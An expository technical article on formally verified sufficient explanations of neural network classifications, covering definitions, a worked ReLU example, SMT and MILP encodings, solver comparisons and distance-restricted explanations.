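# Provably sufficient explanations of neural network decisions, computed with SMT solvers and other complete verifiers

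## What a provably sufficient explanation is

A provably sufficient explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features whose actual values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a network approves a loan application, and the applicant's income and existing debt form such a set. Then no change to the applicant's age, postcode or job history, alone or together, could have turned the approval into a refusal. "Provably" means that a program has established this for every combination of the other features' values, of which there are often infinitely many.

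Provably sufficient explanations belong to formal explainable AI, which applies methods from hardware and software verification to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Most explanation tools in common use rely on heuristics to score or select features. Bassan and Katz argue in *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) that such tools can give skewed results and may fall short of the guidelines of bodies such as the European Union and the OECD. Formal methods take far more computing time, and much of the research is about reducing it.

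### Classifiers, networks and verifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one class from a finite list. An input consists of features, such as an income or the brightness of one pixel, and each feature has a domain, the set of values it may take. In the notation of *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), κ is the classifier and F is the feature space, the set of all combinations of allowed values. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is an actual input and c = κ(v) is its class.

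A neural network computes the class in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training usually adds a softmax step that converts logits into probabilities. Softmax preserves their order, so an analysis of the predicted class can ignore it, as Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues note in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. With only two classes, a network can output the difference between the two logits as a single score, whose sign determines the predicted class.

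A verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and determines whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. To prove that a network has a property, one uses the verifier to check for violations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual competition, in which each specification defines a counterexample. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the specification, and refutes it by producing one that does. The 2026 ranking lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first.

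A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. An incomplete one may return "unknown", typically because it computes only rough bounds on the network's outputs and these are too loose to decide the question. Many tools combine the two approaches. Marabou, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, computes bounds layer by layer and passes them to a complete search procedure. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can need exponential time in the worst case.

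The search procedure in Marabou is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true when the formula may contain arithmetic. The introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* uses the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is either at least 3 or at least 5" as an example. The solver first treats "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" as unrelated true-or-false variables, and finds that the formula would hold if the first were false and the second true. A separate arithmetic component rejects this combination because no number below 3 is at least 5. The solver adds that fact to the formula, searches again and finds no other combination, so it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. ReLU networks suit this method because each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases.

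### Sufficient, subset-minimal and smallest

Take an instance (v, c) and a set S of features. The features in S are the kept features, which stay at their values in v. All the others are free features, and one assignment of values to them is a completion. S is a sufficient explanation if every completion leads to class c:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A single completion with a different class refutes the claim, and the resulting input is a counterexample. In this original definition, the free features range over their whole domains. Many later papers let them vary only within some radius ε of their actual values, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) does.

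The set of all features is always sufficient, because it has only one completion, v itself. It is also useless as an explanation, so the interest lies in small sets, and "small" has two meanings. A subset-minimal explanation is a sufficient explanation that contains nothing superfluous:

S is sufficient, and for every j in S, the set S without j is not sufficient.

To check that no smaller part of S is sufficient, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own. Fixing the value of another feature can only rule out completions, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. If a smaller part of S were sufficient, S would therefore still be sufficient after removing any one feature outside that part.

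A smallest explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest features of all:

S is sufficient, and |S| ≤ |S′| for every sufficient S′.

Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal. The converse fails, because a different set with fewer features can be sufficient even when no feature can be removed from the original set without losing sufficiency.

The opposite question is which features could have changed the outcome. A set Y is contrastive if changing the features in Y, with all others held at their actual values, can change the class:

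there is an x in F with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The formulas imply that Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, match sufficient explanations to an applicant's question "Why did I get the loan?" and contrastive ones to "Why didn't I get the loan?" They also prove that the subset-minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. An explanation must hit every contrastive set because, if it missed one, all the features in that set would be free, and together they could change the class.

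### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with three features x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden nodes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

m = h1 − 0.25·h2 − 0.4

The answer is "yes" when the score m is positive and "no" otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so m = 2.6 and the answer is "yes".

Is feature 3 sufficient on its own? With x3 = 1, the first node becomes h1 = x1 + x2 + 1. If x1 ≤ x2, then h2 is 0 and m = 0.6 + x1 + x2. If x1 > x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and m = 0.6 + 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2. Neither expression falls below 0.6 anywhere in the allowed range, so every completion gives "yes" and {3} is sufficient. The same kind of calculation covers all eight possible sets:

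| Kept features | Completion with the lowest score | Lowest m | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | −0.65 | no |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | −0.65 | no |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | −0.4 | no |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | yes |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 1.35 | yes |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1.6 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 2.6 | yes |

Five sets are sufficient, and two of them are subset-minimal. {3} is minimal because the empty set is not sufficient, and {1, 2} is minimal because neither {1} nor {2} is sufficient. Each of the other three contains {3} plus at least one unnecessary feature. {3} is the smallest explanation because it is the only sufficient set with one feature.

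The minimal contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Lowering x1 and x3 to 0 gives (0, 1, 0), and lowering x2 and x3 to 0 gives (1, 0, 0). Both inputs get a "no", and changing only one feature never flips the answer. The minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each contrastive set are {3} and {1, 2}, which are again the two subset-minimal explanations.

An explanation of this form fixes each kept feature at its exact value, even when a range of values would guarantee the same decision. Here any x3 above 0.7 guarantees a "yes", but {3} covers only x3 = 1. Kolárik and colleagues treat feature sets as a special case of a broader family that also includes intervals and linear conditions on several features at once. These conditions cover more inputs but are somewhat harder to read.

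The same network shows how a sufficient explanation differs from a saliency score, a number that rates how much a feature matters. One common score is the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change in the feature. At (1, 1, 1), with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the gradients of m are 1, 1 and 2. Feature 3 ranks first, which seems to agree with {3}. If the constant 0.4 in the formula for m is replaced by 1.1, the gradients stay the same and the answer at (1, 1, 1) is still "yes", with m = 1.9. But (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) now both give m = −0.1, so neither {3} nor {1, 2} is sufficient any longer, and the subset-minimal explanations become {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The gradients don't reflect this change because they describe the network's behaviour only near (1, 1, 1), and sufficiency depends on the worst completion, which may be far from that point.

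Testing many random completions does not prove that an explanation is sufficient. If only x2 = 1 is fixed in the original network, the answer turns to "no" when x1 + 2·x3 ≤ 0.4, which covers 4 per cent of the completions. Twenty uniform random trials would miss this region about 44 per cent of the time, making feature 2 look sufficient when it is not. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with neural additive models, networks that add up a separate function of each feature. In their example, none of the sampled points on one feature's curve flips the class, but the curve dips far enough between them to do so.

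### Where the idea came from

Prime implicants are the oldest part of the definition. An implicant of a logical formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true, and it is prime if no smaller part of it would do so. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a college admission rule. Applicants must pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of three other conditions: having applied before, having a high grade average or having work experience. "Passed the exam, applied before, high grades" is an implicant but not a prime one, since the first two conditions already secure admission. An applicant named Greg passed the exam, had applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. Two prime implicants fit him, "passed and applied before" and "passed and has work experience", and each is a subset-minimal explanation of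 his admission. Engineers had long used prime implicants to simplify circuits, diagnose faults and analyse system reliability, as *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) recounts.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, brought prime implicants to machine-learning classifiers. They compiled Bayesian network classifiers, which reach a decision by computing probabilities, into decision diagrams that give the same answer on every input, and then computed the explanations from the diagrams. In one case study, the classifier predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. The classification of one Republican had 30 such explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. The method's main weakness is that the compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number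 of features.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018; presented at AAAI 2019) dropped the compilation and applied the idea to neural networks. It uses abduction, which is the search for a hypothesis that, together with a background theory, implies an observation. Here the network is the background theory, its prediction is the observation, and the input's feature values are the possible hypotheses. Logicians already knew that minimal answers to such problems are prime implicants. To test a candidate set, the method encodes the network as constraints, and a solver checks whether the kept values can occur with a different prediction. The solver is an oracle, a component that answers yes-or-no questions, and a user can replace it with a better one without changing the rest of the method.

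Because of this double ancestry, the field has several names for the same concept. Worse, it uses "PI-explanation", short for prime-implicant explanation, in two senses. Shih and colleagues coined the term and formally define it as a subset-minimal set, although their introduction speaks of the "smallest" one. Ignatiev and colleagues also equate subset-minimal explanations with prime implicants, and reserve "shortest" prime implicant for the smallest. Bassan and Katz use "PI-explanation" only for the smallest set. In the three-feature network, {3} and {1, 2} are both PI-explanations in the first sense, but only {3} is one in the second.

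| Kind of set | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient, perhaps with superfluous features | weak abductive explanation (Huang and Marques-Silva); explanation or abductive explanation (Bassan and Katz) |
| Subset-minimal | abductive explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); PI-explanation (Shih and colleagues); sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth); minimal explanation (Bassan and Katz) |
| Smallest | cardinality-minimal explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); minimum explanation or PI-explanation (Bassan and Katz) |
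| Contrastive | weak contrastive explanation (Huang and Marques-Silva); contrastive example (Bassan and Katz) |

Terminology still varies. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) uses "minimal sufficient reason" for the subset-minimal set and equates it with the prime implicant of 2018, while *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses "subset-minimal" and "cardinally-minimal" instead of the older names. Comparing explanation sizes across papers therefore requires checking the definitions, since a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest sufficient set for the same decision.

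## Turning the question into a verifier query

A verifier can't try every completion of a candidate set S, but it can search for a counterexample. For an instance (v, c), it looks for values that meet four conditions at once:

xᵢ = vᵢ for every kept feature i

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every free feature i

y is the output that the network computes from x

y gives a class other than c

The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the feature's domain, or vᵢ − ε and vᵢ + ε if the explanation allows changes only within a radius ε. If some input x meets the conditions, they are satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample. If no input does, they are unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and S is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues express the same step in logic, writing C for the kept values, F for the network and E for the prediction. C and F together imply E exactly when "C and F and not E" is unsatisfiable.

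Papers label the outcomes differently. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines the answer as "Yes" when no counterexample exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

A SAT answer is easy to confirm by running the network on the counterexample and checking the predicted class. The features in which the counterexample differs from v also form a contrastive set. The tool VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) saves the counterexamples it finds while building an explanation and returns one for each kept feature, without extra computation. An UNSAT answer is harder to check because it comes with no single input to try.

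### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Ignatiev and colleagues write them for a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which handles linear constraints over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. For a node with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights a₁ to aₙ, bias b and output y, their encoding adds a slack variable s and a switch z:

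a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b = y − s

z = 1 → y ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}

The two lines with arrows are indicator constraints, which apply only when the switch z has the stated value. Suppose the weighted sum is −1. With z = 0, the slack s must be 0, so y would be −1, which violates y ≥ 0. With z = 1, y must be 0 and s is 1. The only solution therefore has y = 0, which is the ReLU's output. If the sum is 2, the same reasoning leaves only z = 0, s = 0 and y = 2. If the sum is 0, z can take either value, and y is 0 in both cases.

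The encoding is exact, meaning that for every input, the constraints allow only the output the network computes. The big-M encoding instead replaces each indicator constraint with an inequality that contains a large constant. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid it because choosing the constant requires good bounds on each node's values.

The encoding is exact only if the activation function is piecewise linear. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so no finite set of linear cases reproduces them. Wu and colleagues explain that Marabou starts with a linear approximation of these functions and refines it where it is too loose.

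### Two queries worked by hand

The three-feature network answers "yes" at (1, 1, 1), so a counterexample is an input with m ≤ 0. To test whether {3} is sufficient, the query is:

x3 = 1, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1 = h1 − s1

x1 − x2 = h2 − s2

z1 = 1 → h1 ≤ 0, z1 = 0 → s1 ≤ 0

z2 = 1 → h2 ≤ 0, z2 = 0 → s2 ≤ 0

h1, h2, s1, s2 ≥ 0 and z1, z2 ∈ {0, 1}

m = h1 − 0.25·h2 − 0.4

m ≤ 0

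With x3 = 1, the weighted sum in the first node is x1 + x2 + 1, which is at least 1, so z1 must be 0 and h1 = x1 + x2 + 1. The sum in the second node, x1 − x2, ranges from −1 to 1, so z2 can be 0 or 1. These are the two cases from the earlier hand calculation. If z2 = 1, then m = 0.6 + x1 + x2, and if z2 = 0, then m = 0.6 + 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2. In both cases m is at least 0.6, so m ≤ 0 is impossible. The query is therefore UNSAT, and {3} is sufficient.

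This result depends on the switches' indicator constraints. Without them, a solver could set x1 = x2 = 0 and h2 = s2 = 4. The equation x1 − x2 = h2 − s2 would still hold, and m would be 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4. This counterexample is false because the real network computes h2 = 0 at this input.

To test {1}, the query fixes x1 = 1 and frees x2 and x3. The weighted sums are now x2 + 2·x3 and 1 − x2. Neither can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their sums through unchanged and m = 1.25·x2 + 2·x3 − 0.65. Setting x2 = x3 = 0 gives the input (1, 0, 0) with m = −0.65, so the query is SAT and {1} is not sufficient. Any completion with m ≤ 0 satisfies the query, so a solver may return (1, 0.5, 0), where m = −0.025, instead of the completion with the lowest score.

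### Several classes, ties and probabilities

With n classes, the network predicts a class other than c when at least one of the other n − 1 classes has a higher logit. VeriX and its successor VeriX+ run a separate query for each other class j, with the same conditions on the input and the assertion y_c < y_j on the logits. The set is sufficient only if every query is UNSAT, so one SAT answer refutes it. For a network that recognises the ten digits, checking one candidate set can take nine queries. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so a procedure that tests each pixel once could need 7,056 queries for one image.

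In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this number in VeriX+ by checking likely rival classes first, from highest logit to lowest at the actual input. If the network classifies an image as a "2" and gives "8" the second-highest logit, the tool first checks whether changing the free pixels can produce an "8". A SAT answer makes the other eight queries unnecessary. When the set is sufficient, the ordering does not reduce the number of queries, because the tool must rule out every rival. Across six image classifiers, the ordering cut the average time per explanation by between 9 and 36 per cent and left the explanations the same size. The largest saving was on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where the average fell from 1,617 to 1,034 seconds.

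De Palma and colleagues combine the comparisons with the other classes into one number, the logit of c minus the largest other logit. A proof requires a strictly positive lower bound on this difference.

The two formulations treat ties differently. VeriX+ accepts a set even if some completion makes two logits equal, whereas the condition used by De Palma and colleagues rejects it. The difference matters if the network's tie-breaking rule would favour the rival. If the constant 0.4 in the three-feature network's m is replaced with 1, the lowest score with x3 = 1 is exactly 0, at (0, 0, 1), where the network outputs "no". A query that asserts m < 0 is then UNSAT and wrongly certifies {3}, while one that asserts m ≤ 0 is SAT. The non-strict query is the safer default because at worst it keeps a feature that a favourable tie-breaking rule would have made unnecessary. It also suits the basic simplex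 method, which Katz and colleagues note must be extended to handle strict inequalities.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so these queries can leave it out, which keeps the constraints linear. An explanation may also need to guarantee a level of confidence, such as a probability above 0.9 for "yes". With two classes, this condition is still linear because it is equivalent to m > ln 9, or about 2.2, where the score m is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. The set {2, 3} guarantees the answer "yes" but a score of only 1.6, which is too low. With three or more classes, a probability threshold involves a sum of exponentials, which the exact linear encoding does not cover.

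### Numerical outputs and categorical inputs

A regression network returns a number, and almost any change to the input changes that number slightly, so requiring an identical output would make nearly every feature necessary. VeriX therefore defines a set as sufficient if every completion keeps the output within a tolerance δ of its original value. The counterexample search has two parts, one for outputs above f(v) + δ and one for outputs below f(v) − δ. Wu, Wu and Barrett used this version for an aircraft taxiing system that estimates the plane's distance from the centre line using a camera image of 27 × 54 pixels.

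If m is the output of the three-feature network, its value at (1, 1, 1) is 2.6. Keeping only x3 confines m to between 0.6 and 2.6, so {3} is sufficient for δ = 2 but not for δ = 1. Keeping x2 and x3 confines m to between 1.6 and 2.6, which is just enough for δ = 1. The user has to choose δ, and a smaller tolerance generally requires keeping more features.

A network usually receives a categorical feature as several inputs, which an explanation should keep or free together. Housing status, for example, might enter as three inputs for "owner", "tenant" and "other", of which one is 1 and the other two are 0. When they are free, the query must require that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up to 1. The MILP encoding can state this directly, since Ignatiev and colleagues allow real, integer and Boolean features. For colour images, Bassan and colleagues similarly keep or free a pixel's three colour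 channels together, so an image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 features instead of 3,072.

If a verifier accepts only a range for each input, it may return an applicant who is half owner and half tenant. An UNSAT answer is still valid, because the ranges include all the real categories. But a SAT answer may rest on an impossible applicant, so the explanation may keep features it does not need.

### How solvers settle the query

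Every complete method must handle ReLUs whose inputs may be positive or negative. In the worst case, n such ReLUs give 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and the methods differ in how they avoid examining most of them. Features kept in the explanation make queries easier. Each one is a constant, which Marabou removes before the search begins, and fewer free features usually mean narrower ranges inside the network. Bassan and colleagues point out that queries get harder as an explanation shrinks, because more features can vary.

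Reluplex builds on the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that lie outside their bounds. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily lets the pair violate the ReLU rule. Once all variables are within their bounds, it repairs the pairs that violate the rule, and splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input, and ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, raises the output to 0.5, adjusts the hidden nodes and the input to match, and finishes without a split. Splitting a ReLU also tightens bounds elsewhere in the network. In their aircraft networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough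 to determine which linear case applied to each of the others. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but now uses the DeepSoI procedure by default. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU rules, reduces the total by a partly random search, and splits the ReLU that affects the total most.

De Palma and colleagues describe branch-and-bound as working through a list of unresolved subproblems that at first contains only the original query. For each subproblem, the verifier first searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it computes a lower bound on the difference between the logit of c and that of its closest rival. If this bound is positive, the verifier removes the subproblem from the list. If not, it picks an undecided ReLU and splits the subproblem into two, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. If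 the list becomes empty, the set is sufficient. Some verifiers divide the ranges of the input features instead, but splitting ReLUs works better when there are many features. Since the list can grow exponentially, practical tools set a time limit.

Branch-and-bound can finish the query for {3} without splitting. Interval arithmetic puts h1 between 1 and 3 and h2 between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1 − 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.35. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.6 because h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 never occur together, but the proof only needs it to be positive. If the constant 0.4 were 0.8, the interval bound would be −0.05, which is too low to prove the result. Splitting the second ReLU would then show that m is at least 0.2 in both cases.

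### Which solver to use

Early comparisons favoured MILP solvers over general-purpose SMT solvers. In the experiments they presented in 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues tested both on twelve small datasets, with networks of one hidden layer and at most 20 nodes. They chose Yices2 as the best of four SMT solvers and used CPLEX as the MILP solver. On average time per subset-minimal explanation, CPLEX was faster on nine datasets and Yices2 on two. On the remaining dataset, called cleveland, Yices2 failed to explain every sample within the limit of 1,800 seconds. The longest runs show a larger gap than the averages:

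| Dataset (features) | Yices2, average (s) | Yices2, longest (s) | CPLEX, average (s) | CPLEX, longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting (16) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| cleve (13) | 3.32 | 60.74 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| auto (25) | 2.69 | 37.38 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| backache (32) | 5.08 | 22.21 | 0.85 | 2.75 |
| cleveland (13) | unfinished | unfinished | 0.34 | 1.02 |

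The performance gap between the MILP and SMT solvers was larger on MNIST images. The networks had 15 or 20 hidden nodes and distinguished only two digits. The MILP solver took 52.86 seconds per explanation on average, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 queries. None of the SMT solvers produced an explanation for any image within an hour.

These results are weak evidence about SMT solvers designed for neural networks, which Ignatiev and colleagues did not test. They chose solvers that could add and remove constraints between queries, as their procedure required. Katz and colleagues had already compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours. The queries concerned two networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. The commercial optimiser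 Gurobi solved three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues attribute the poor SMT results to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and to exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating-point arithmetic. Direct support for ReLUs therefore seems to matter more than the choice between SMT and MILP. Marabou now combines SMT and MILP in an optional mode, in which it tightens the bounds itself and passes the remaining problem to Gurobi.

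Another early response to the slowness of SMT solvers was to encode less of the network. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) first encoded an entire MNIST network with 32 hidden nodes and asked the solver Z3 for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when all other pixels are set to zero. Z3 solved 41 of 100 images. Their method, SMUG, uses gradients to rank the neurons in the first layer and encodes only the most important ones. The solver then looks for the fewest pixels that keep those neurons active. SMUG worked on Inception-v1, a large image classifier, where the selected regions covered 17 per cent of the image on average. But it does not prove sufficiency, because its formula leaves out the deeper layers, so the prediction could change even if the chosen neurons stay active, and because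 it only considers setting the removed pixels to zero, not to other values.

Recent explanation tools pass the whole network to a specialised verifier. VeriX+ uses Marabou. Bassan and colleagues use CORA, which computes sets that enclose all possible outputs. De Palma and colleagues build on the branch-and-bound framework OVAL and its implementation of α,β-CROWN. Switching between verifiers is becoming easier because the field has agreed on common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for the conditions on inputs and outputs. The eight teams in the 2025 verification competition worked from files in these formats, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

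## Choosing how far the free features may move

If the free features may take any value in their domains, a sufficient explanation gives the broadest possible guarantee, but it may have to fix nearly every feature. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier of three real-valued features. It outputs class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and class 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1), where the class is 1, any free feature can grow until it breaks one of the conditions, so the only sufficient set is all three features. If the free features may change by at most 1 in total, fixing x1 alone is sufficient, because 4·x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3.

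Explanations of the second kind are called distance-restricted. For a radius ε, a set S is sufficient if:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c.

The only new part is the condition on ‖x − v‖, the distance between x and the actual input v. Subset-minimal, smallest and contrastive sets are defined as before, with the same condition added.

How far the free features may move depends on the norm as well as the radius. The Chebyshev norm (l∞) is the largest change in any one feature, the Manhattan norm (l1) is the sum of all the changes, and the Euclidean norm (l2) is the straight-line distance. In an image of 784 pixels, a Chebyshev radius of 0.05 lets every free pixel change by up to 0.05 at once, while a Manhattan radius of 0.05 limits the sum of their changes to 0.05. The Chebyshev norm is the easiest for a verifier to handle, since it only sets a lower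 and an upper bound for each feature. The Manhattan norm adds a linear constraint on the total change, and the Euclidean norm adds a quadratic one.

An earlier proposal, in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), used the Hamming distance, which counts how many features change, regardless of how much each one changes. Unrestricted explanations are the special case where the radius equals the number of features, because every input is then within the radius.

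### The link to adversarial robustness

A classifier is ε-robust at an input v if every input within distance ε of v gets the same class as v. An input within that distance that gets a different class is an adversarial example. Checking for one is the same verifier query as before, with no features kept. So if the classifier is ε-robust at v, the empty set is a sufficient explanation, and the only subset-minimal one.

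Papers differ in how they treat ε-robust inputs. Izza and colleagues accept the empty set as an ordinary explanation. Wu and colleagues say in the VeriX paper that such an input has no valid explanation and that the user needs a larger ε to get a meaningful one. The choice affects published average explanation sizes, because leaving out ε-robust inputs removes every explanation of size zero.

Within a given radius, a minimal contrastive set is a set of features that an attacker could change to alter the prediction, where changing only some of them would not be enough. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the hitting-set duality between these sets and the subset-minimal explanations still holds at every fixed radius and for every norm. If there is no adversarial example within the radius, there are no contrastive sets to hit, so the only subset-minimal explanation is again the empty set. *Efficient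 Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses the duality to list explanations of both kinds and to compute feature-importance scores from the lists.

The practical benefit of limiting how far the free features may move is that robustness tools can compute explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva require that a tool can fix chosen features at their actual values, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and finds one whenever one exists. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) concludes that explaining a prediction is about as hard as deciding robustness, except that the number of features determines how many queries are needed.

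Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier formal explainers had handled only a few tens of ReLUs. Computing explanations took longer at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.05, because the larger radius leaves more space to search. They could handle larger networks partly because they limited the radius, but also because they used Marabou instead of a general-purpose solver and each explanation needed only five queries, one per input, compared with 784 for the digit images in the earlier experiments.

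### The three-feature network at growing radii

In the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), every feature is already at its upper limit, so under the Chebyshev norm a free feature ranges from 1 − ε to 1. The score is lowest when all free features are at 1 − ε. If no feature is kept, the first node then gives 3 − 4ε and the second gives 0, so m = 2.6 − 4ε. This reaches 0, and the answer becomes "no", at ε = 0.65. The same calculation for single features gives:

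- {1}: lowest m = 2.6 − 3.25ε, which reaches 0 at ε = 0.80
- {2}: lowest m = 2.6 − 3ε, which reaches 0 at ε ≈ 0.867
- {3}: lowest m = 2.6 − 2ε, which stays at or above 0.6

All sets of two or three features are sufficient at every radius. The subset-minimal explanations therefore change three times as ε grows. Each range in the table includes its lower end.

| Radius ε | Minimal contrastive sets | Subset-minimal explanations |
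|---|---|---|
| below 0.65 | none | the empty set |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.80 to 0.867 | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} |
| 0.867 to 1 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {3}, {1, 2} |

At ε = 0.7, an attacker has to change all three features to change the decision, so fixing any one of them is enough to guarantee it. At ε = 1, changing two features can change the decision, and the last row matches the unrestricted result.

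Izza and colleagues proved that a set that is sufficient at one radius is sufficient at every smaller radius, and that a set that is contrastive at one radius is contrastive at every larger one. A subset-minimal explanation, however, may stop being subset-minimal when the radius shrinks or grows. In this example, {1, 2} is subset-minimal at ε = 1 but not at 0.82, where {2} is enough, and {1} is subset-minimal at 0.7 but not sufficient at 0.82. The number of subset-minimal explanations can rise or fall as the radius grows. It falls from three to two here and from two to one in an example by Izza and colleagues, contrary to Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that it never falls.

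The choice of norm affects which explanations are subset-minimal, as well as the scale of the distances. In this network, the nearest input with the answer "no" is at a Chebyshev distance of 0.65, a Euclidean distance of about 1.05 and a Manhattan distance of 1.48. Under the Manhattan norm, the smallest change that alters the answer uses the allowed distance on feature 3 first and then on feature 2, reaching (1, 0.52, 0). Feature 1 stays at 1, so fixing it does not prevent the change. Therefore {1} is not a subset-minimal explanation at any Manhattan radius, although it is one at Chebyshev radii between 0.65 and 0.80.

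### Text: neighbouring words instead of a radius

A network that classifies text first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar roles lie close together. The features are words, but the verifier works on the embeddings, which have no natural upper and lower limits. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) argues that unrestricted changes would usually force the explanation to include the whole text. Even with a small radius of ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire review.

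La Malfa and colleagues therefore prefer to define the allowed changes by the vocabulary. For each free word, they find the k words with the closest embeddings and let the free word's embedding move anywhere in the smallest box that contains those k embeddings. With k = 15, a sufficient explanation guarantees that the predicted sentiment stays the same if each free word is replaced by any of its 15 nearest neighbours, in any combination. They found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and verification was faster with the boxes.

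The VeriX paper describes this as a finite, discrete set of changes, but the box is continuous and covers more than the word swaps. If the neighbours of a word were at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box would also contain (1, 1), where there may be no word. As with the applicant who is half owner and half tenant, a proof of sufficiency remains valid, but the explanation may include a word that could have been dropped. Words that are close in the embedding may also differ in meaning. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which groups words by the sentiment they signal.

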